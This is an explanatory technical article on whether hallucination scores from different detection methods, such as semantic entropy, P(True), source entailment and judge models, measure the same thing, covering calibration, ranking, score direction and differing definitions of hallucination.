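# Whether hallucination scores mean the same thing across detection methods

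## What is a hallucination score, and what would make two of them comparable?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce fluent but unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Most tools for detecting them give each answer a hallucination score, often between 0 and 1. These tools tend to use the same range, but they can calculate the score in entirely different ways.

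A score of 0.6 for a summary of a news article can be a pass on one tool and a bad result on another. Vectara's *Hallucination Evaluation Model*, a small open model, compares a text with its source and scores it from 0 (a hallucination) to 1 (fully consistent). Its developers suggest a threshold of 0.5, so the summary passes. In their own example, "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" gets 0.61 against a source in which a man walks into a bar and buys a drink. Mastra, a toolkit for building AI applications, has a hallucination metric on which 1.0 means that the output contradicts every statement in the supplied context and 0.5 means that it contradicts half of them, so 0.6 is a bad result. Reversing one scale would not make the scores comparable, because Vectara's number is an estimated probability and Mastra's is a share of statements.

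### Hallucination and factual error

A hallucination is content in a model's output that is not supported by the evidence used to check it. That evidence can be a text the user supplied, the knowledge the model should have learned in training, or the facts of the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, distinguishes two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the input, as when a model working from a document writes something the document contradicts or does not support. An *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it.

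Bang and colleagues distinguish factual errors from hallucinations. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. This has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and a model is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A confident description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist is an extrinsic hallucination.

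Other researchers classify hallucinations differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) divides them into *factuality* errors, which conflict with the real world or invent things, and *faithfulness* errors, which depart from the prompt, the context or logic. Under that scheme, the Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination. The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the older usage of Ji and colleagues (2023), a statement in a summary was extrinsic if the source neither confirmed nor denied it. In the newer usage, the same statement is intrinsic because the supplied text doesn't support it. Two papers can therefore both report extrinsic hallucinations but count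 different things. A score's *target* is the kind of error it is supposed to track.

### Scores for answers, rates for models

A hallucination score applies to one answer, or to one *claim*, a single checkable statement extracted from a longer answer. A hallucination rate describes a whole model, and is the percentage of its answers or claims, on some set of tasks, that count as hallucinated. The two are often connected by a *threshold*, the score beyond which an answer is flagged. Vectara, for its public leaderboard, has each model summarise the same articles and runs its detector on every summary. It counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination and reports the percentage of articles whose summaries contain one. The rate doesn't show how far below the threshold a summary scored. If two of a model's ten summaries fall below 0.5, its rate is 20% whether those two score 0.49 or 0.01.

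Some hallucination scores apply to a question rather than to a particular answer. Kang and colleagues distinguish these from scores for a question and answer together. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how widely repeated answers to one question vary in meaning, so a right answer and a wrong answer to that question receive the same score.

A score depends on the full procedure, or *detection method*, which includes the inputs, helper models, prompts and settings as well as the formula. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, recommends that comparisons report where a detector's supervision came from, how its developers calibrated it and how it combines partial scores into a final one.

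### Checking a score against labels

To test whether a score works, researchers need *labels*, which are verdicts by people or a model on which answers are hallucinated. Agnimo and colleagues use both human and model labels. The human labels come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied passages. Annotators marked each stretch of text that conflicts with the passage or lacks support in it, and an answer with even one marked stretch is labeled hallucinated. For three HalluLens tasks, the labels come from a *judge model*, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer or claim has support.

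When correctness is a matter of degree, researchers must also choose a cut-off for "correct", and that choice can change which method performs best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions by their word overlap with reference answers. With the same answers and hallucination scores, a simple score based on the probability of the answer's words looked worse than the other methods when the cut-off was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8.

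The usual summary of a score's quality is *AUROC*, the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

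Calibration concerns the values themselves. A *calibrated* score equals the observed frequency of hallucination. With S for the score and H = 1 for a hallucinated answer, the condition is

$$P(H = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every value } s$$

so that among ten answers with a score of 0.8, eight are hallucinated on average. Vectara's *HHEM v2 A New and Improved Factual Consistency Scoring Model* makes this claim for a later version of the company's detector, with the scale the other way up: 0.8 there means an 80% chance that the output is consistent with its input.

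Since few answers share exactly the same score, researchers sort answers into bins of similar scores and average the gaps. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left| h_b - \bar{s}_b \right|$$

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, h_b is the share of those that are hallucinated, and s̄_b is their average score. Suppose five answers score 0.8 and three of them are hallucinated (a frequency of 0.6), while five others score 0.2 and one of them is hallucinated (a frequency of 0.2). The gaps between score and frequency are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

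A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on the other. If 30% of answers are hallucinated, a tool that gives every answer a score of 0.3 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* to distinguish ranking from calibration. They surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty scores, of which 146 test the scores against the correctness of answers. Of those, 81 report only ranking measures. A large part of the published evidence therefore concerns how scores rank answers, and gives no basis for treating a particular score as a particular risk.

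Calibration also depends on the *base rate*, the share of answers in a set that are hallucinated, which can vary widely between sets of questions. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small open models on three sets of questions and found a base rate of 93% on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and about 2.5% on grade-school science questions. If a certain score is four times as common among hallucinated answers as among sound ones, then 80% of the answers with that score are hallucinated when the base rate is 50%, but only 17% are when the base rate is 5%.

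### Four requirements

The question about the two scores of 0.6 now splits into four, each of which can fail on its own terms.

1. The scores point the same way. (Failure: 0.9 is an alarm in one tool and a pass in the other.)
2. They order answers the same way. (Failure: one tool puts answer A above answer B, and the other puts B above A.)
3. Equal numbers go with equal frequencies of hallucination. (Failure: of the answers that score 0.6, 60% are hallucinated with one tool and 10% with the other.)
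4. They concern the same target. (Failure: one tool checks "Paris" against the document about Mars, the other against an encyclopedia.)

Hallucination scores can run in opposite directions, which is easy to correct but can be hard to notice. CVS Health's *uqlm*, a Python library for hallucination detection, returns scores on which higher means a lower likelihood of hallucination, and subtracting them from 1 reverses the direction. Agnimo and colleagues reversed two of the 46 scores they compared for the same reason, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, applies one orientation rule to all of them. Confident AI defines its hallucination metric as the share of context documents that the output contradicts, so higher is worse. In DeepEval, the same company's open-source library, the hallucination metric is the share of documents with which the output is consistent, so higher is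 better.

A score can also run backwards even when its formula is right. Cherif defined six methods so that a higher score meant more hallucination, but on the small models' answers, three of them gave non-hallucinated answers slightly higher scores than hallucinated ones. For semantic entropy, Cherif's explanation is that small models tend to converge on a popular misconception when they are wrong and phrase the answer in varied ways when they are right. The other two, the judge model and the method that checks claims against retrieved documents, gave nearly all answers the same score, so their reversal, in a single run on 600 answers, may be little more than noise. Cherif flipped all three scores before reporting results, which requires labels showing which answers are hallucinated. A user without labels could not know that a score needed flipping.

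The same score may rise for one kind of hallucination and fall for another. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) computed scores from the internal state of a Llama model on template answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts. One of these, the "hidden score", detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.94. But incoherent answers, which repeated themselves with a different number each time, almost always scored below the correct ones (AUROC 0.03). Reversing the score would catch the incoherent answers but miss the irrelevant ones.

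Matching order is a stricter requirement than matching direction, and two tools can have the same AUROC without meeting it. If the two hallucinated answers in the four-answer example swap scores, the AUROC remains 0.75, but the answer that ranked first is now third. Agnimo and colleagues checked for such disagreement among the seven scores with the best average AUROC. Three scores based on token probabilities (the probabilities a model assigns to the words and word-pieces it produces) ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.78, where 1 means identical order. A score based on contradictions between repeated answers correlated only weakly with those three.

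A shared 0-to-1 range is most misleading when readers take it to imply equal frequency. Huang and colleagues found that some scores stay between 0 and 1 by construction while others exceed 100, which is a visible mismatch. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection Commercial vs Open Source A Deep Dive* covers a less visible one between two versions of the company's detector that share the same range and direction. On hallucinated summaries from RAGTruth, which ought to score near 0, the median was at most 0.063 with the commercial version and at least 0.643 with the open one. A score of 0.6 is therefore ordinary for a hallucinated summary in the open version but far above the typical value in the commercial one.

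Two scores could meet this requirement without being calibrated, if both were wrong by the same amount. In practice, the plausible way to meet it is to calibrate both on the same target and on similar answers. Even then, the two scores can differ on every answer. For example, the tool that gives 0.3 to everything could be compared with one that gives 0.9 to a quarter of the same answers and 0.1 to the rest. Both can be perfectly calibrated, but only the second is useful for finding hallucinations.

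Rescaling cannot make two scores comparable if they measure different things. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind CVS Health's library, defines hallucinations as "false or misleading content", whereas Vectara's detector checks consistency with a source. Given "Paris" and the document about Mars, a perfect detector of falsehood would report no risk and a perfect detector of unsupported content would report the maximum, and both would be correct. The problem extends to test results. Agnimo and colleagues remark that comparing performance across benchmarks with different definitions "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

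### Which uses need which requirements

Few uses need all four. A team with one tool and time to review fifty answers a day can sort by score and check the riskiest first. The tool only has to rank riskier answers above safer ones for the kind of error the team cares about, so the exact scores don't matter. If the team changes tools and wants its reviewers to see the same fifty answers, the two tools' scores must agree in direction and order.

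Two tools can share a threshold, such as a rule to block any answer scoring above 0.6, only if their scales point the same way, a given score corresponds to the same frequency of faults in each, and both detect the same kind of fault. The rule lets through far more risk from one tool than from the other if the frequencies differ, and it blocks answers for different reasons if the tools detect different faults. Even when all three conditions hold, the tools may disagree about individual answers.

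To weigh costs, a team needs scores that are probabilities as well as comparable. If a review costs €1 and reliably catches an error that would otherwise cost €5, reviewing saves money on average whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%. The team can set its threshold at 0.2 only if the score is calibrated for the answers its software handles.

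## What does each kind of method compute?

Suppose you ask a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". One detection method scores that answer using the probability the model gave to each token. Another asks the question five more times and measures how much the answers vary. Others ask the model whether Canberra is right, compare the answer with a text, or examine the network's internal values. Each method produces a single number, but it can be a probability, a count, a share of claims or a distance.

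The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. Kang and colleagues distinguish black-box, gray-box and white-box methods. Black-box methods need only the text of the answers, and gray-box methods also need token probabilities. White-box methods need the network's internal values, so they require running the model locally. Some methods work from a single answer, while others need several answers to the same question and take more computation.

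### Sequence probability

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability, given the question and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, so researchers usually work with its negative logarithm, the *negative log-likelihood*:

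$$U_{\text{NLL}} = -\ln P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. It is 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it has no upper limit.

The names of these scores can mislead. Agnimo and colleagues checked the code of LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores, and found that its "Maximum Sequence Probability" returns the negative log-likelihood, so a user who expects a probability may get a score of 5. They also found that its "Perplexity" returns the logarithm of perplexity.

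One minus the sequence probability stays between 0 and 1. It is the chance that the model, sampled again, would write anything other than this exact answer, and it depends heavily on length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, and a score of 0.40. A 100-token answer has a sequence probability of about 0.006 and a score of 0.994. The longer answer looks almost certain to be bad, even though its tokens are just as probable.

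Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect:

$$U_{\text{LN}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both answers now score 0.051 nats per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of this number, about 1.05 for both. Its reciprocal is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.95, and subtracting that mean from one gives both answers a score of 0.05. The 100-token answer can thus score 0.994 or 0.05, depending on which of two standard formulas the developer chose.

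Neither formula is right for every task. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. That can be roughly true, but it may not hold for trivia questions, where the expected answer is a few words and a long reply may well be a sign of uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the length-normalised form because it has had some success in practice, but notes that it has little theoretical justification.

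Other scores use more than the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Mean token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens at each step. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69 nats. If 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 4.1 nats. The chosen token adds 0.69 nats to the negative log-likelihood in both cases.

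*Pointwise mutual information* compares each token's probability with and without the question. A token with probability 0.9 given the question and 0.1 without it contributes −2.2 nats, because the question made it much more likely. A score near zero means that the model would have written much the same answer without the question, so the answer may have little to do with the question. Negative scores are reassuring and a score near zero is a warning, whereas zero is the best possible negative log-likelihood.

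### Agreement between sampled answers

A model can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Consistency methods use this variation and assume that repeated answers should agree if the model has the information it needs and vary if it doesn't.

Suppose five sampled answers to the question about Australia are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". They fall into three groups by meaning, of sizes 3, 1 and 1. A natural score is one minus the average agreement over all pairs. With K answers,

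$$U_{\text{pair}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \text{agree}(y_j, y_k)$$

Five answers make ten pairs. Only the three pairs within the Canberra group agree, so the mean agreement is 0.30 and the score is 0.70. The score ranges from 0, when all pairs agree, to 1, when none do.

Another score is one minus the share of answers in the largest group. Three of the five answers say Canberra, so this score is 0.40. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, or 0.8 with five answers, because the largest group always contains at least one answer. LM-Polygraph calls this score LabelProb, which Agnimo and colleagues consider misleading because the score measures how far the answers fall short of unanimity and doesn't use token probabilities. A simpler score, NumSet, is the number of groups, which is 3 here and can range from 1 to K.

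These three scores apply to the question, so they are the same whichever answer the user sees. *LUQ* (2024), a paper on scoring long texts, explains that SelfCheckNLI instead compares only the main answer with the samples. If agreement is either yes or no, a main answer of "Canberra" disagrees with two of the five samples and scores 0.40, while "Sydney" disagrees with four and scores 0.80.

All these methods need a rule for deciding whether two answers agree. In Cherif's version, a model splits each answer into claims, and agreement is the number of shared claims divided by the number of distinct claims across both answers. If one answer contains claims A and B and the other contains B and C, they share one of three claims, so their agreement is 0.33. Measures of word overlap take less compute, but they give a high hallucination score to answers that say the same thing in different words.

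Many methods use a *natural language inference* (NLI) model for this step. This classifier takes two texts and estimates three probabilities: that the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be too), that the first contradicts the second, and that it does neither, which is called neutral.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also starts from repeated answers, but it measures how evenly they spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023 because ordinary entropy rises when a model can phrase the same answer in several ways. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers into one with a probability of 0.9 reduces the entropy to 0.33 nats.

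The method has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. ("Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but as an answer to the question it does.)
3. Estimate the probability p of each of the M groups and compute the entropy:

$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \ln p_m$$

The simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and use it when token probabilities are unavailable. For the answers about Australia, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

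$$U_{\text{SE}} = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. It reaches its maximum, ln K for K answers, when they all differ in meaning. That maximum is 1.61 nats for five answers and 2.30 for ten. Cherif divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. In the example, 0.95 divided by ln 5 is 0.59, so the entropy is 59% of the largest value that five answers could produce. The score is not the fraction of answers that are wrong or that disagree.

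If token probabilities are available, the method can weight each group by the probability of its answers. Suppose the three Canberra answers account for 90% of the total probability of the five samples, and the other two account for 5% each. The semantic entropy of the same five answers is then 0.39 nats instead of 0.95.

The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues originally used has a different range. It averages the negative logarithms of the group probabilities and gives every group equal weight:

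$$U_{\text{SE}}^{2023} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln P(C_m \mid x)$$

The original estimator gives 1.20 nats for the two groups in the Paris example, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of two groups cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the estimator has no upper limit. Semantic entropy was among the scores that exceeded 100 in tests by Huang and colleagues. The 2024 version by Farquhar and colleagues rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1, because length normalisation could otherwise push them above 1.

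The result depends on what counts as the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 sampled answers by hand and found that their NLI model judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Some of the remaining cases have no clear answer. When a Llama model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues' method put these replies in separate groups and flagged the answer. Both replies agree with the reference answer, 1998, so this was a false alarm for a user who only wanted the year.

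A long answer, such as a biography, contains many claims, and two versions may differ only because one covers the person's family and the other their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extract each claim and have a model write questions that the claim would answer. They sample three new answers to each question, add the original claim, and compute the semantic entropy of the four answers. The claim's score is the average over its questions.

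### Graph measures: EigV, Deg and Ecc

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives an example where this is awkward. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" or "Greece", which are neither the same nor completely different. The paper's three measures use degrees of similarity instead.

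Each sampled answer becomes a point in a network, and the link between answers i and j has a weight W between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (equivalent), usually taken from an NLI model. Adding up the weights in row i gives the *degree* of answer i, which shows how similar it is to the sampled answers overall. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, the *normalised Laplacian* is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

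This matrix is useful because its eigenvalues reveal clusters. If the answers form separate groups with no links between them, L has exactly one eigenvalue of 0 for each group. *EigV* extends this count to partial similarities:

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

An eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the total, one of 0.4 adds 0.6, and one above 1 adds nothing. EigV is therefore roughly the number of different meanings, from 1 up to K. If similarity is scored only as yes or no, EigV is exactly 3 for the Canberra answers. On real answers it usually falls between whole numbers. Ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd gave slightly over 2, and ten to a question about what caused the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death gave almost 6.

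*Deg* is the average missing similarity:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} W_{ij}$$

In the Australian example, Deg is 0.56 and the pairwise disagreement is 0.70. The two calculations are almost the same, but Deg also compares each answer with itself. An answer always agrees with itself, so these extra comparisons lower the result and keep Deg from exceeding 0.8 when there are five answers.

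The degrees also give a score for each answer. Dividing an answer's degree by K gives its average similarity to the whole set, and subtracting that from one gives its score, which is 0.40 for a Canberra answer and 0.80 for "Sydney". Lin and colleagues found that such answer-level scores generally predicted the quality of individual answers better than a single score for the whole question did.

*Ecc*, short for eccentricity, turns the answers into points in space. The eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues of L supply the coordinates, so similar answers lie close together. With v for an answer's coordinates and v̄ for the center of all the answers,

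$$U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert v_i - \bar{v} \rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 when all the answers coincide and grows as they spread out. Huang and colleagues list its range as 0 to 1, but for answers in groups of 3, 1 and 1, with three eigenvectors, this formula gives 1.41. The difference may arise because the double bars in their definition can also denote a matrix norm, which would never exceed 1 here. Lin and colleagues call the answer-level versions of Ecc and Deg "hardly interpretable" in raw form and recommend calibrating them.

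They also found that the choice of similarity measure matters more than the choice between EigV, Deg and Ecc. Similarity can be the probability that one answer entails the other, or one minus the probability that it contradicts the other. Asked why the plague in Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers including "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". These answers neither contradict nor entail each other, so EigV was low with the contradiction-based measure and high with the entailment-based one.

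### P(True) and stated confidence

A model can also assess its own answer. *P(True)* prompts the model with the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model assigns to the token "True". One minus this probability is the hallucination score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

LM-Polygraph again uses a logarithm. Agnimo and colleagues used LM-Polygraph to compute −ln P(True), which has a minimum of 0 and no upper limit. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.22, and 0.05 becomes 3.0.

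The prompt also differs between versions. Farquhar and colleagues first list several sampled answers as brainstormed ideas, then ask the model about the most probable one. They also include up to 20 solved examples that show which earlier answers were right. A user without access to token probabilities can ask the model the true-or-false question ten times and use the fraction of "True" replies as the score. This score can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

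Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence, is a number the model writes as text. Huang and colleagues ask the model for a figure between 0 and 100%, and explain that 80% means an 80% certainty that the answer is correct and a 20% chance that it is not. Subtracting the figure from 100% gives a hallucination score. The prompt defines the figure as a probability, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match how often the model is right.

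Cherif's self-evaluation method has the model rate its confidence in each claim from 1 to 10. The score is 1 minus one-tenth of the average rating. Cherif gives the range as 0 to 1, but the lowest possible rating is 1, so the score can't go above 0.9.

### Entailment by a source text

NLI models can also compare an answer with evidence. The evidence is the first text, a claim from the answer is the second, and the entailment probability shows how strongly the evidence supports the claim. In Cherif's version, a language model splits the answer into N claims, and a search for similar text finds the most relevant passage e for each claim c. The score is one minus the average entailment probability:

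$$U_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(\text{entailment} \mid e_j, c_j)$$

It is 0 if the evidence certainly entails every claim and 1 if it entails none of them.

There are several ways to turn an NLI model's three probabilities into one score. Suppose the model gives a claim 0.2 for entailment, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. One minus the entailment probability gives a score of 0.8, while the contradiction probability alone gives 0.1. *LUQ*, which applies NLI to pairs of sampled answers, drops the neutral probability and rescales the other two to sum to 1, so entailment becomes 0.67 and the score is 0.33. The model's output is the same in all three cases, but the scores differ because each formula treats claims that are merely absent from the evidence differently.

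A related method by Cherif searches Wikipedia and other sources for evidence instead of relying on the supplied text. It multiplies each passage's entailment probability by a relevance score and keeps the highest result among five passages. For example, a passage with an entailment probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.5 scores 0.45. This score is between 0 and 1, but it is not the probability of entailment.

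### Share of claims a judge finds unsupported

A judge model can replace the NLI model and give a verdict on each claim. The score is then a simple fraction:

$$U_{\text{judge}} = \frac{\text{number of unsupported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

In Cherif's version, the judge splits the answer into claims and decides whether the context and general knowledge support each one. An answer with four claims, one of them unsupported, scores 0.25. The possible scores depend on the number of claims, so an answer with a single claim can score only 0 or 1.

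A score of 0.25 from the NLI method could instead come from four claims that each have an entailment probability of 0.75, none of them clearly invented. The judge's fraction doesn't show how many errors there are, since one unsupported claim out of four and ten out of forty both score 0.25. It also isn't the probability that the answer contains an error, because an answer that scores 0.25 certainly contains one if the judge is right.

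The fraction can also count different things. Cherif counts claims in the answer, Mastra's metric counts contradicted statements in the context, and Confident AI's counts contradicted documents. If an answer contradicts one of two documents and each contains ten statements, a single error could score 0.5 by documents and 0.05 by statements.

### Distances and trained probes on internal states

While a model produces text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. White-box methods look for signs of hallucination in these numbers.

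The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a hidden state is. Researchers first collect hidden states from a set of training examples and compute their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values vary together. For a new answer with hidden state h, averaged over its tokens, the distance is

$$U_{\text{MD}} = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

If each answer had only one value, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 16 has a distance of 3. Kang and colleagues give the formula without the square root, which would make the distance 9. The minimum is 0, for a hidden state at the average, and there is no maximum. A low value means that the answer resembles the training examples, but it may still be incorrect.

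The raw distance also depends on the size of the network. If a hidden state has 4,096 values and they follow the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes, a typical training example lies about 64 (the square root of 4,096) from the average. The same distance would be extreme in a much smaller network. A *relative* version subtracts the distance to a second average, computed from general web text, so it can be negative.

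*EigenScore* measures agreement between hidden states. It samples ten answers, takes the hidden state of the last token of each, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. States that point in many different directions give a high score. If all ten answers are identical, nine of the eigenvalues equal a small constant that the formula adds, which is 0.001 in the setup of Agnimo and colleagues. The logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9, so the score is usually negative in this case.

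*AttentionScore* uses attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. It adds up the negative logarithms of the weights that tokens give to themselves. Agnimo and colleagues include both prompt and answer tokens in the sum, so a longer prompt tends to raise the score.

A *trained probe* is a small classifier that learns from labeled answers. Farquhar and colleagues use logistic regression on the model's final hidden state to predict whether an answer is correct. Written as a hallucination score, the formula is

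$$U_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the output is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. Unlike most of the other scores, this output is already an estimate of the probability of an error. But the estimate is based on particular training questions, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the probe performed worse on questions from other datasets.

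### A shared range is a convention of arithmetic

The same five answers about Australia have now produced eight scores. Four are on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.70 for pairwise disagreement, 0.59 for semantic entropy divided by its maximum, 0.56 for Deg and 0.40 for one minus the largest group's share. With a threshold of 0.5, the first three would flag the question but the last would not. The other scores are 0.95 nats for semantic entropy before division, 3 for both NumSet and EigV, and 1.41 for Ecc. None of the calculations involves checking whether Canberra is the capital.

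Any score can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it starts at 0 and has a known maximum, one can divide by that maximum. If it starts at 0 and has no maximum, one can replace each value u with 1 − e^(−u), which turns the negative log-likelihood into one minus the sequence probability. These steps preserve the order of the answers but add no information about how often answers with a given score are hallucinated, so putting two methods' scores on the same range doesn't make them mean the same thing.

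Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that uncertainty measures "are not necessarily commensurate". They were referring mainly to the measures' different ranges, but the two worked examples show that the problem remains when the ranges match. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with more than 30 methods for predicting whether an answer is true. Unlike uncertainty measures, its raw scores are higher for answers more likely to be true. Some lie between 0 and 1 and others between minus infinity and 0, so the library includes tools for converting them to a common range.

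In the following table, K is the number of sampled answers, and every score points towards more risk as it rises.

| Score | Range | Unit | Lowest value means | Highest value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0 to ∞ | nats | every token had probability 1 | the exact wording was very improbable |
| One minus sequence probability | 0 to 1 | probability | as above | as above |
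| Length-normalised negative log-likelihood | 0 to ∞ | nats per token | every token had probability 1 | tokens were improbable on average |
| One minus mean pairwise agreement | 0 to 1 | share of pairs | all answers agree | no two answers agree |
| One minus largest group's share | 0 to 1 − 1/K | share of answers | all answers agree | all answers differ |
| Semantic entropy (discrete) | 0 to ln K | nats | one meaning | K equally common meanings |
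| Semantic entropy divided by ln K | 0 to 1 | share of the maximum | one meaning | K equally common meanings |
| EigV | 1 to K | approximate number of meanings | one meaning | K unrelated meanings |
| Deg | 0 to 1 − 1/K | average missing similarity | all answers equivalent | all answers unrelated |
| Ecc | 0 to √(K − 1) | distance | all answers coincide | answers far apart |
| One minus P(True) | 0 to 1 | probability of a token | "True" was certain | "True" had no probability |
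| 100% minus stated confidence | 0 to 100% | percentage written by the model | the model states full confidence | the model states no confidence |
| One minus mean entailment probability | 0 to 1 | average probability | evidence entails every claim | evidence entails no claim |
| Share of unsupported claims | 0 to 1 | share of claims | judge finds support for all | judge finds support for none |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 to ∞ | standard deviations | hidden state at the training average | hidden state far from the training examples |
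| Trained probe | 0 to 1 | estimated probability of error | classifier predicts a correct answer | classifier predicts a wrong answer |

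## Do the methods count the same thing as a hallucination?

Two hallucination scores can have the same range and direction but respond to different faults. If a model guesses a date, it will probably guess a different one next time, and the source is unlikely to contain it. A score that measures disagreement between answers and one that measures lack of support in a source will then both be high. The scores differ when the model repeats an answer that the source doesn't support, whether the answer is true or false.

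Four kinds of score illustrate how much methods can differ in what they count. A *consistency score*, such as semantic entropy, rises when repeated answers disagree. A *source-entailment score* rises when the supplied text doesn't support the answer, and a *fact-checking score* rises when outside evidence, such as an encyclopedia, doesn't support it. A *self-assessment score*, such as one minus P(True), rises when the model gives its own answer a low probability of being true. To separate differences in target from mistakes, we assume the entailment model never errs and the encyclopedia is complete and correct.

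### Five answers, four scores

The methods can give different results for a true statement that is absent from the source. Suppose an article reports on a conference in Canberra without mentioning that the city is Australia's capital, and a model's summary places the conference in "Canberra, the capital of Australia". The source-entailment score should rise, but the fact-checking score should not. The self-assessment score depends on whether the prompt asks if the statement is true or if the article supports it. The consistency score should stay low if the method involves asking the model directly for Australia's capital. If the method compares whole summaries, most of the others will omit the detail, so the score rises if the formula treats omission as disagreement but stays low if it counts only contradictions.

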